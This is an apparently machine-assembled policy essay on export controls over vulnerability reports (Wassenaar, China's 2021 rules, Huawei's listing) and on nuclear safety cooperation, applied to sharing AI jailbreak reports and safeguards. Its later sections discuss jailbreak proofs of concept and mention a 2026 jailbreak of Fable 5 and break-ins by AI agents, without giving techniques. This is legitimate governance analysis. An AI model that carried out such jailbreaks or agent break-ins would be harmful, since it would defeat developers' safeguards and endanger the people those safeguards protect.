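In the 12 days between the notice and the patch, an attacker could have used Chen's report to break into computers all over the world. He could not have left out the details an attacker would need, because the developers needed them too. He also had to send the report from China to the United States at once. An export licence usually takes weeks, and someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

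### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on which weapons and dual-use goods should be subject to export controls. Its members decide by consensus, and each then writes its own export rules. In December 2013 the 41 members, including the United States, Russia and most European Union countries, added a control connected with "intrusion software". The term means programs that evade or defeat a device's protections to take data, change it or run an outsider's instructions.

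They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware such as FinFisher to governments that used it against dissidents. The control covered three things:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software specially designed for the same purposes;
- technology required to develop intrusion software.

The list covered technology, including knowledge that helps people write intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Someone who crossed a border with an infected phone would therefore not be exporting spyware. But a detailed explanation of how to exploit an unknown flaw counts as that kind of knowledge, and it is also the main content of a good vulnerability report. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned that the wording would do extensive harm to security research and defensive software, and proposed an alternative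 that would still protect dissidents.

On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export cybersecurity items to any country except Canada. According to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, the rule included products that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) warned that companies might need licences even to work with their own affiliates or with partners in the closest allied countries. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that the control on technology would have covered many proofs of concept. The exclusion for published information was little help to researchers who warned a software maker privately, because a private warning is not a publication.

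Some of the objectors sold security products and had a commercial reason to oppose licensing. But Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance and supported controls on spyware, made a similar criticism. It wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

The best-known loss was in Japan, which had already adopted the control. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a Tokyo contest that awarded researchers prizes for breaking into phones and then gave the details to the phones' makers. The company blamed the difficulty of getting licences in real time. Contestants have to hand over a working exploit on the spot, so nobody could have waited for a licence, though the company's lawyers may have been too cautious.

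### Four years to repair the wording

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that Commerce officials gave up the draft within about two months and promised another. The US government later decided not to apply the 2013 control at all. The Export Compliance Training Institute describes a letter in which the government also promised to ask the other members to delete the control. In December 2016 the other members refused to make the changes the US wanted, and on 7 December 2017 they kept the control but added two exemptions.

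The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work. The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, however dangerous the details are. A researcher can send a foreign software maker a full account of an exploit without a licence under this control, but a company that teaches a foreign police force to write spyware still needs one.

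CyberScoop reported, citing Katie Moussouris, a disclosure expert who helped negotiate the changes, that researchers would no longer need a licence to sell or share their tools abroad. This goes further than the text, which exempts only the exchange of technology for these two purposes. The controls on specially designed equipment and software remained, although the members also exempted ordinary software updates. In her own article, quoted in Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), Moussouris made the narrower claim that "specific cross-border sharing activities" were exempt.

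Amending the international text took four years. The Commerce Department published an American rule with similar exemptions in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. American researchers therefore never had to work under the original control, and most of the harm fell on people in countries that had adopted it sooner. But the United States also went without this control on spyware exports for more than eight years after the 2013 agreement. A narrower original text could have protected both researchers and dissidents.

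### China's 2021 rules and the Log4j sanction

Chinese regulators published the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) lists the issuing bodies as the internet regulator, the police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

Sources disagree about who must report software flaws under Chinese law. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover, while the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says the duty falls on Chinese providers of network products. *Dragon Tails* is closer to the law's text, which requires providers to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of a flaw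 in their product and only encourages others who find flaws to report them. Providers will often have to report a flaw before a patch exists.

The rules also prohibit anyone from disclosing an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* presents this as a general ban, without the exception. Chen could therefore lawfully tell Apache about the Log4j flaw, but not a foreign bank that used Log4j or a foreign incident-response team until the flaw became public. According to the security company Intrinsec (2024), publishing details of a flaw during major national events requires the police ministry's consent.

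Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache but did not tell MIIT, which heard about it from someone else. In December 2021 the ministry suspended the company from its threat-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, the South China Morning Post reported. It promised to improve its compliance. The state-run *Global Times*, in *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, quoted experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies.

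The suspension cost Alibaba Cloud little money, but it was a severe penalty for what the company had done. Alibaba Cloud had not written Log4j, so on a strict reading the rules only encouraged it to report the flaw to MIIT. After the suspension, a Chinese security team would be unwise to treat reporting as optional. If Alibaba Cloud had reported within two days of its message to Apache, MIIT would have known about the flaw by 26 November, ten days before the patch.

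### Do the reports reach state hackers?

MIIT has a defensive reason to want early notice. Chinese banks and ministries also used Log4j, and with early notice they could have begun looking for vulnerable computers. But security services can also use an unrepaired flaw to attack. Cary and Del Rosso traced reports from MIIT's database to other bodies, including a part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* concludes from their work that state-sponsored hackers receive the reports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says outright that the intelligence agency exploits the reports.

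The evidence that the reports reach the agency is stronger than the evidence that its hackers have used them. In November 2022 Microsoft linked Chinese groups' greater use of undisclosed flaws to the new rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded from this that fears of stockpiling had "likely" come true. The timing fits, but defenders may also have become better at detecting such attacks, and Chinese state hackers had other suppliers of flaws. Proof would require showing that a flaw reported to MIIT was later used in an attack before the maker had fixed it, and outsiders could rarely see both the report and the attack.

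The United States also keeps some flaws for its own use. Under an official process, the government weighs a flaw's intelligence value against public safety and generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses a recommendation that Washington strengthen its supply of exploits. The main difference from China is that American law does not require private companies to report their unpatched flaws to the government.

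It is harder to say whether the 2021 rules reduced the number of reports from China. The clearest change came in 2018, when China stopped its teams from competing in hacking contests abroad. The Atlantic Council found that Chinese teams had dominated the leading contests and company reward programmes for at least a decade, and that their dominance of the contests ended abruptly that year. Comparing reports from before and after September 2021 would mean allowing for that withdrawal, for American sanctions on some Chinese security firms and for researchers who report anonymously. Reporting to foreign makers also remains legal, so the number of reports could stay the same even if the ministry learned of more flaws before they were fixed.

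### Huawei after its 2019 listing

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. American companies then needed a licence to send it almost anything subject to the export rules, even low-sensitivity technology classed as EAR99. The Commerce Department soon saw that this could leave phones and networks open to attack. On 20 May it issued a 90-day exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), which let people tell Huawei about security flaws in products that Huawei owned, possessed or controlled. It also allowed work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks.

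The IEEE, an American engineering association that publishes journals and standards, barred Huawei's staff on 22 May from reviewing papers it had not yet accepted. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend contact with the association. On 2 June the IEEE lifted the restriction after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post. The IEEE said it had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk. The NeurIPS organisers made much the same mistake with sanctions law in 2026.

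Huawei's staff still could not join closed technical discussions. IEEE (2019) guidance defined a meeting as open if any interested and technically qualified person could attend for a reasonable fee and take notes. A conference on antennas can meet this definition, but nearly every discussion of an unrepaired flaw falls outside it.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which depends on such discussions, had 492 teams in 92 countries when it suspended Huawei in September 2019. Fierce Network reports that Huawei lost access to groups that exchanged details of threats and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. FIRST said the law required the suspension. Cisco and Juniper, which compete with Huawei, had representatives on its board, but FIRST's explanation is more plausible than rivalry because it said publicly that it regretted the decision and would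 work with Commerce on Huawei's participation.

Commerce's temporary exemption covered only flaws in items that Huawei owned, possessed or controlled. A warning about a Cisco router in Huawei's possession could qualify, but FIRST's members also exchange information about malware and other threats, which the exemption did not mention. In August Commerce had also begun to require a signed statement from Huawei before anyone relied on the exemption. FIRST cited changing regulations in general when it suspended Huawei, so only the timing connects this requirement with the suspension. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but a European directory of response teams, TF-CSIRT, still listed Huawei as a non-member in an entry last changed in November 2025. FIRST also suspended a team from the Russian company Kaspersky in March 2022.

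The US Commerce Department made the exemption for vulnerability reports permanent in August 2020, when it let the rest of the temporary licence expire. Its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), says companies warned that customers would be at risk if Huawei could not repair its devices. The department accepted this argument and said the exemption would advance US national security, but kept it limited to items that Huawei owned, possessed or controlled.

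The permission for standards work had ended in August 2019, and companies asked for it back, arguing that the United States could not influence international standards unless American firms took part. A rule of 18 June 2020 let them share EAR99 technology, and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, with Huawei when contributing to a standard in a recognised standards organisation. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2020) asked Commerce to clarify that the rule also covered certification and testing whether products conform to a standard. In September 2022 Commerce included these activities and extended the permission to other organisations on the Entity List.

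### Writing similar exemptions for AI

Neither an exemption for reports nor one for standards would cover everything AI developers and testers need to share. The table shows how each would apply to five exchanges with a foreign organisation.

| What the sender wants to share | Exemption for flaw reports | Exemption for standards work |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, with the developer of the affected model | Yes | No |
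| The same jailbreak, with a developer whose model may have the same weakness | Under the Wassenaar wording, probably; under the Huawei wording, only if it affects a model that the recipient owns, possesses or controls | No |
| Access to the repaired model, to check the repair | Only if the text expressly includes access | No |
| A format for incident reports or a procedure for running tests | Usually unnecessary | Yes, if the authors intend to publish it |
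| Secret test questions about weapons | No | No |

The Wassenaar exemption is the better template for jailbreak reports. The Commerce Department could permit anyone to report a jailbreak to the people responsible for a model's safeguards, or analyse it with them, to fix those safeguards. The exemption would have to apply to the Entity List and to private licensing letters as well as to the control list. Otherwise a laboratory could tell most foreign developers about a jailbreak but would still need a licence to tell a listed Chinese one.

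"Jailbreak" is harder to define than "vulnerability". Log4j's developers never intended it to run a stranger's commands, so everyone could agree that it had a flaw. Whether a chatbot's answer is a failure depends on what its developer meant it to refuse, which varies between developers. A legal definition could refer to each developer's published rules, but that would give developers with vague rules less protection.

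The proof of concept is another difficulty. A researcher can prove that she controls a computer by making it open the calculator, but to prove that a jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, she may have to produce the instructions. An exemption could cover the prompt and a short extract while keeping the full answer under export control, though the developer might then need specialists to judge how serious the failure was.

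When a company runs the model on its own servers, it is easy to identify who is responsible for the repair. The developer of a downloadable model cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded, but companies that host them can add filters, so those hosts would have to count as responsible too. Nobody could repair the copy on an attacker's own computer, so a report about it would be useful mainly for warning potential victims.

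Access to a model needs a separate provision because the 2017 exemptions cover only information. They would not have let a British tester run the Amazon jailbreak on Fable 5 in June 2026. Commerce could permit access for named testers for as long as a repair takes, which would be narrower than the standing exemption for allied institutes.

Laboratories could already use the exemption for standards work to agree on some test methods, such as how many times to run a test, how to report uncertainty or how to score a jailbreak's severity. But the exemption covers only standards intended for publication, and testers keep questions about weapons secret. They could publish the test procedure as a standard and get licences to share the questions, as long as the procedure does not reveal how to get a model to show a dangerous ability.

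An American exemption also cannot control what happens to a report after it reaches China. If Chinese regulators treated a jailbreak as a vulnerability in a network product, a Chinese developer that received a jailbreak report from an American laboratory would have two days to pass it to MIIT. The laboratory could reduce the risk by fixing its own model before sending the report, but the ministry might still learn of a prompt that worked on other companies' models.

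## Nuclear weapons and reactor safety between rival states

Proposals for governing AI draw on past international cooperation on the safety of nuclear weapons and reactors. In December 1962 a US official publicly described the locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without permission. This gave the Soviet Union, the main military rival of the US, safety advice that was much harder to misuse than a software vulnerability report, which can help its recipient attack other people's computers. Later administrations helped other countries with weapon safety while bound by a law that makes nearly all knowledge of weapon design secret. The companies that run nuclear power stations have shared more safety information, and since the early 1990s Western and former Soviet-bloc operators have inspected one another's plants.

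### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It protects against unauthorised use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally. Separate devices protect against accidents, for example by keeping a missile's warhead unarmed until sensors detect the acceleration of a launch.

The United States developed PALs mainly because of the weapons it kept in Europe. Around 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found a nuclear-armed aircraft ready to take off with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) documents that President John F. Kennedy approved an urgent programme in June 1962 to put PALs on the weapons in Europe.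 The earliest locks took codes of three or four digits. Later ones take longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They also sit so deep inside the weapon that trying to bypass them should ruin it.

The American military resisted PALs at first. It came to accept them partly because commanders could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. A PAL can therefore make a nuclear force easier to use. Adoption was slow, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

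### What the Soviet Union learned

The Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The political scientist Dan Caldwell wrote in 1987 that the Kennedy administration thought Soviet leaders might have lacked confidence in their control over the weapons. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to tell the Soviets about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. On 19 December, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's officials, described the system in general terms at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. In 1963, reportedly with the administration's approval, American scientists explained it to Soviet colleagues in Dubrovnik at a meeting of Pugwash, a forum where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers.

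By these accounts, the Americans shared the principle that a government can keep control of distant weapons if using them requires a code that only the leadership can release. McNaughton did not give out circuit diagrams. The Dubrovnik talks are less well documented, so it is harder to say how much technical detail the scientists added. But the principle was probably enough, since Soviet engineers could design a coded switch themselves.

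Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety assistance helps explain why this worked. As Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. An early PAL was simple enough to explain in a speech, but a modern one would be much harder to share because it depends on the layout of the weapon around it.

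The Soviet Union installed similar locks, and a commander of its rocket forces is said to have acknowledged receiving the American information. That information may not have caused the decision, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want central control. They showed no interest when American negotiators were prepared to tell them more during the talks on preventing nuclear accidents that led to a 1971 agreement. Britain, a much closer ally, apparently saw a demonstration of PALs and chose not to adopt them.

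RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the episode. Contacts between experts can make later cooperation possible, and a country that makes a rival's AI safer must take care not to make it more capable as well. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. That is sound advice for most technical work, but the PAL disclosure was technical and still carried little risk, because it was general and left the engineering to the recipient.

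### Information that is secret from its creation

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The government reads the act as covering even a weapon design that a physicist works out at home from public sources. In 1979 it used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

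American AI researchers have more freedom, because publishing a bomb design, unlike publishing most AI research, does not make it lawful to share.

The original act of 1946 banned nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the first atomic bombs. Congress loosened it in 1954 and again in 1958, when it allowed the government to give weapon design information to close allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. At the time, only Britain qualified.

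France did not, so officials looked for a way to help without handing over Restricted Data. Under a procedure they called "negative guidance", or "Twenty Questions", French designers described their plans and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. The Americans did not have to describe their own weapons. But the method followed the wording of the act more closely than its purpose, because a hint that one of two designs would not work could save the French months of work.

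The public learned of this in 1989 from Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton. He wrote that a secret programme covering missiles, weapons technology and weapons safety had begun in 1973. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* uses declassified documents to date its start to 1970–71. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* finds that the documents support the essentials of Ullman's account but only partly confirm the negative guidance. The documents show that the White House approved advice on nuclear safety procedures along with aid to the French missile programme.

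The legality of the help is still disputed. Ullman argued that it broke the 1958 amendment but conceded that officials had taken care to respect the limits on disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House denied any violation and said it was wrong to call the cooperation covert when both governments knew about it. The Atlantic Council says Washington may have broken the spirit of the law and at times its letter. The documents may never settle the matter, because so much depended on conversation. People Ullman interviewed doubted that anyone knew what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch.

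Loral's engineers gave similar help when they questioned China's explanation of its 1996 rocket crash, and the company paid a large penalty. The White House had approved the help to France, which it regarded as an ally that already had nuclear weapons. The same technique can therefore be government policy or an offence, depending on who authorises it and who benefits.

### Russia, China and Pakistan

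After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States feared that someone would steal or sell Soviet warheads. Congress set up the Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid for armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, safer railway cars and secure storage. American engineers did not need to know what was inside a Russian warhead to protect it with a blanket. By the 1995 budget, the programme had about $1.27 billion available, including for dismantling weapons.

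Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together from 1994 to 2005 on problems such as how to confirm that a container held a real warhead without revealing its design. One solution they explored was an information barrier, which measures the object but shows the inspector only whether it passed. The scientists agreed security guidelines in advance and concentrated on procedures and general techniques. In 1994 Congress also amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the government could exchange some Restricted Data with Russia for use in dismantling weapons, but the two countries never concluded the agreement that such exchanges required.

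A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories began in 1994 and ended in 1999, amid the espionage accusations that the Cox Committee had publicised. Its end shows how political conflict can stop safety work, even when that work concerns guarding and accounting for dangerous material. The two governments later tried again and jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

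The United States gave Pakistan more limited help. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million since the September 2001 attacks helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Officials debated sharing PALs and decided that the law did not allow it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also made it harder to share safety technology with newer nuclear powers. It recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and forbids those states to help others "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Harvard scholar Steven Miller concluded in 1993 that sharing weapons technology with a newer nuclear power would breach the treaty even if the only motive was safety. Others reply that a lock for an existing weapon does not help anyone to acquire one. Their reading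 fits the treaty's purpose better, though helping a newer nuclear power keep its arsenal safe could also make it easier for other countries to justify building their own.

Pakistan also objected, because its officials feared that American equipment inside their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch". Pakistan says it developed its own code locks, which avoided both the legal problem and the need to trust the supplier.

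### American reactor operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the mistake in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn its other customers, but the warning did not go out. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

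The American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It circulates reports of faults and near misses, and it organises inspections in which engineers from other companies take part:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a power station.
2. The team watches people at work in the control room and on maintenance, and compares what it sees with common standards.
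3. INPO gives the managers a confidential report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5.
4. Chief executives learn how the other companies' plants scored at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its American members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, every operator may also have to contribute to the damages after a serious accident at any American reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their plants.

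Confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also keeps the public from checking whether INPO is strict enough. In 1984 a campaign group asked the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for reports that INPO had given the commission on condition that they stay private. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992 that the commission could refuse, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally publish them. AI laboratories could use a similar argument to protect voluntary incident reports from public records requests, although it would not stop a congressional subpoena.

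INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure probably forced them out faster than a regulator could have, but it worked only after the regulator had closed the plant.

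### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 also had a precedent. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had an accident with some of the same causes, but Soviet authorities did not pass on the full lessons to other plants. Chernobyl gave Western operators reason to care about plants they could neither regulate nor inspect, because the accident spread radioactive material across borders and weakened political support for nuclear power in other countries. Italy, for example, closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987.

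Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, led the effort to bring nuclear plant operators together. The operators met in Paris in 1987 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. The Moscow centre let operators of Soviet-designed plants join without reporting to a Western organisation. Staff from the two blocs visited one another's plants, and peer reviews followed. Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors, hosted one of the first reviews in 1992.

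WANO's members exchange reports on how they run their plants and leave weapons and most reactor design to others. This limited scope helped because the Chernobyl reactor type was developed from reactors built to make plutonium for bombs. An engineer could explain how a control-room crew missed an alarm without discussing that history. As operators, members could also agree on practical matters without waiting for their governments to settle larger disputes. Mikhail Gorbachev's more open policies made the arrangement much easier, and Soviet operators probably could not have joined five years earlier.

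American reactors became safer and more reliable after 1979. Between 1980 and 2000, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one, and output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. INPO tracked both measures and pressed its members to improve them. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, companies with better records bought weaker plants, and some poor performers closed. The figures are consistent with INPO's claim to have helped, but they do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

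The evidence for WANO is weaker because its reviews are confidential and outside conditions changed at the same time. Western governments paid for safety improvements at Soviet-designed plants in the 1990s, and several countries closed their oldest reactors. The system also missed serious dangers. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the 1977 warning, belonged to INPO when workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. Fukushima's owner belonged to WANO, whose reviews before the 2011 disaster concentrated on daily operation and gave little attention to whether a plant could withstand a large tsunami. After the disaster, WANO reviewed plants more often and began to cover emergency preparations and aspects of design.

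### Testing the comparison with AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early attempts to control atomic energy, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The usual criticisms are that:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has a narrow use;
- inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software;
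- private companies lead AI development;
- AI changes quickly, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if nobody can copy the policy. It can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. Finding that a nuclear institution would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but the standard is low enough that almost any well-studied technology could meet it. The selection of works may also favour the analogy. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI and engage closely with a nuclear case, so a critic who rejected the comparison without studying such a case would not appear among the 43 works.

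The difference in ownership seriously weakens the weapons cases as precedents for AI. Kennedy could decide what to tell Moscow because his government owned the weapons and the knowledge. An American president who wanted to share a method for resisting jailbreaks would need a company to provide it. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI is concentrated enough for nuclear-style governance. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps in the supply of advanced chips. His argument assumes that the best models will keep needing vastly more computing power, and he accepts that it would weaken if better algorithms reduced that need. Concentration would also help governments control who trains a large model more than it would help developers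 exchange warnings. Hatz also notes that published model weights have no direct nuclear equivalent.

The reactor operators are a closer match because many of them are private companies with valuable secrets. However, when they founded INPO, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant could not use what he saw to take its customers. AI laboratories compete directly, so they also have to consider antitrust law. They have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared liability. Congress could create one by making every large developer contribute to the damages when any model causes a disaster, though insurers would struggle to set premiums with so little history.

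A permissive action link (PAL) was easy to share because engineers could describe it without describing the bomb. Some AI safeguards can also be described separately from the model. For example, a developer could explain in general how classifiers like Fable 5's work without revealing how it trained the model. Safety training that also makes a model more useful is harder to separate. Classifiers also protect less against theft than PALs do. A modern PAL should disable a stolen bomb when a thief tampers with it, but anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without the classifier.

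Even a separable safeguard can encourage risk-taking. Locks on nuclear weapons made them easier to disperse, and Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can increase danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. A laboratory that trusted a competitor's jailbreak filter might release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Laboratories that share a safeguard therefore have a reason to share its test results too, so that the recipient learns where it fails.

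Visible accidents gave the nuclear industry a strong reason to cooperate. Monitors in Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. But the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that a tank of radioactive waste had exploded in the Urals in 1957. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, such as the Medicare breach, were easier to overlook than a damaged reactor. A work by Ortega, included in Hatz's review, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would be especially useful for near misses like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, which do no visible harm and are easy to treat as somebody else's problem.
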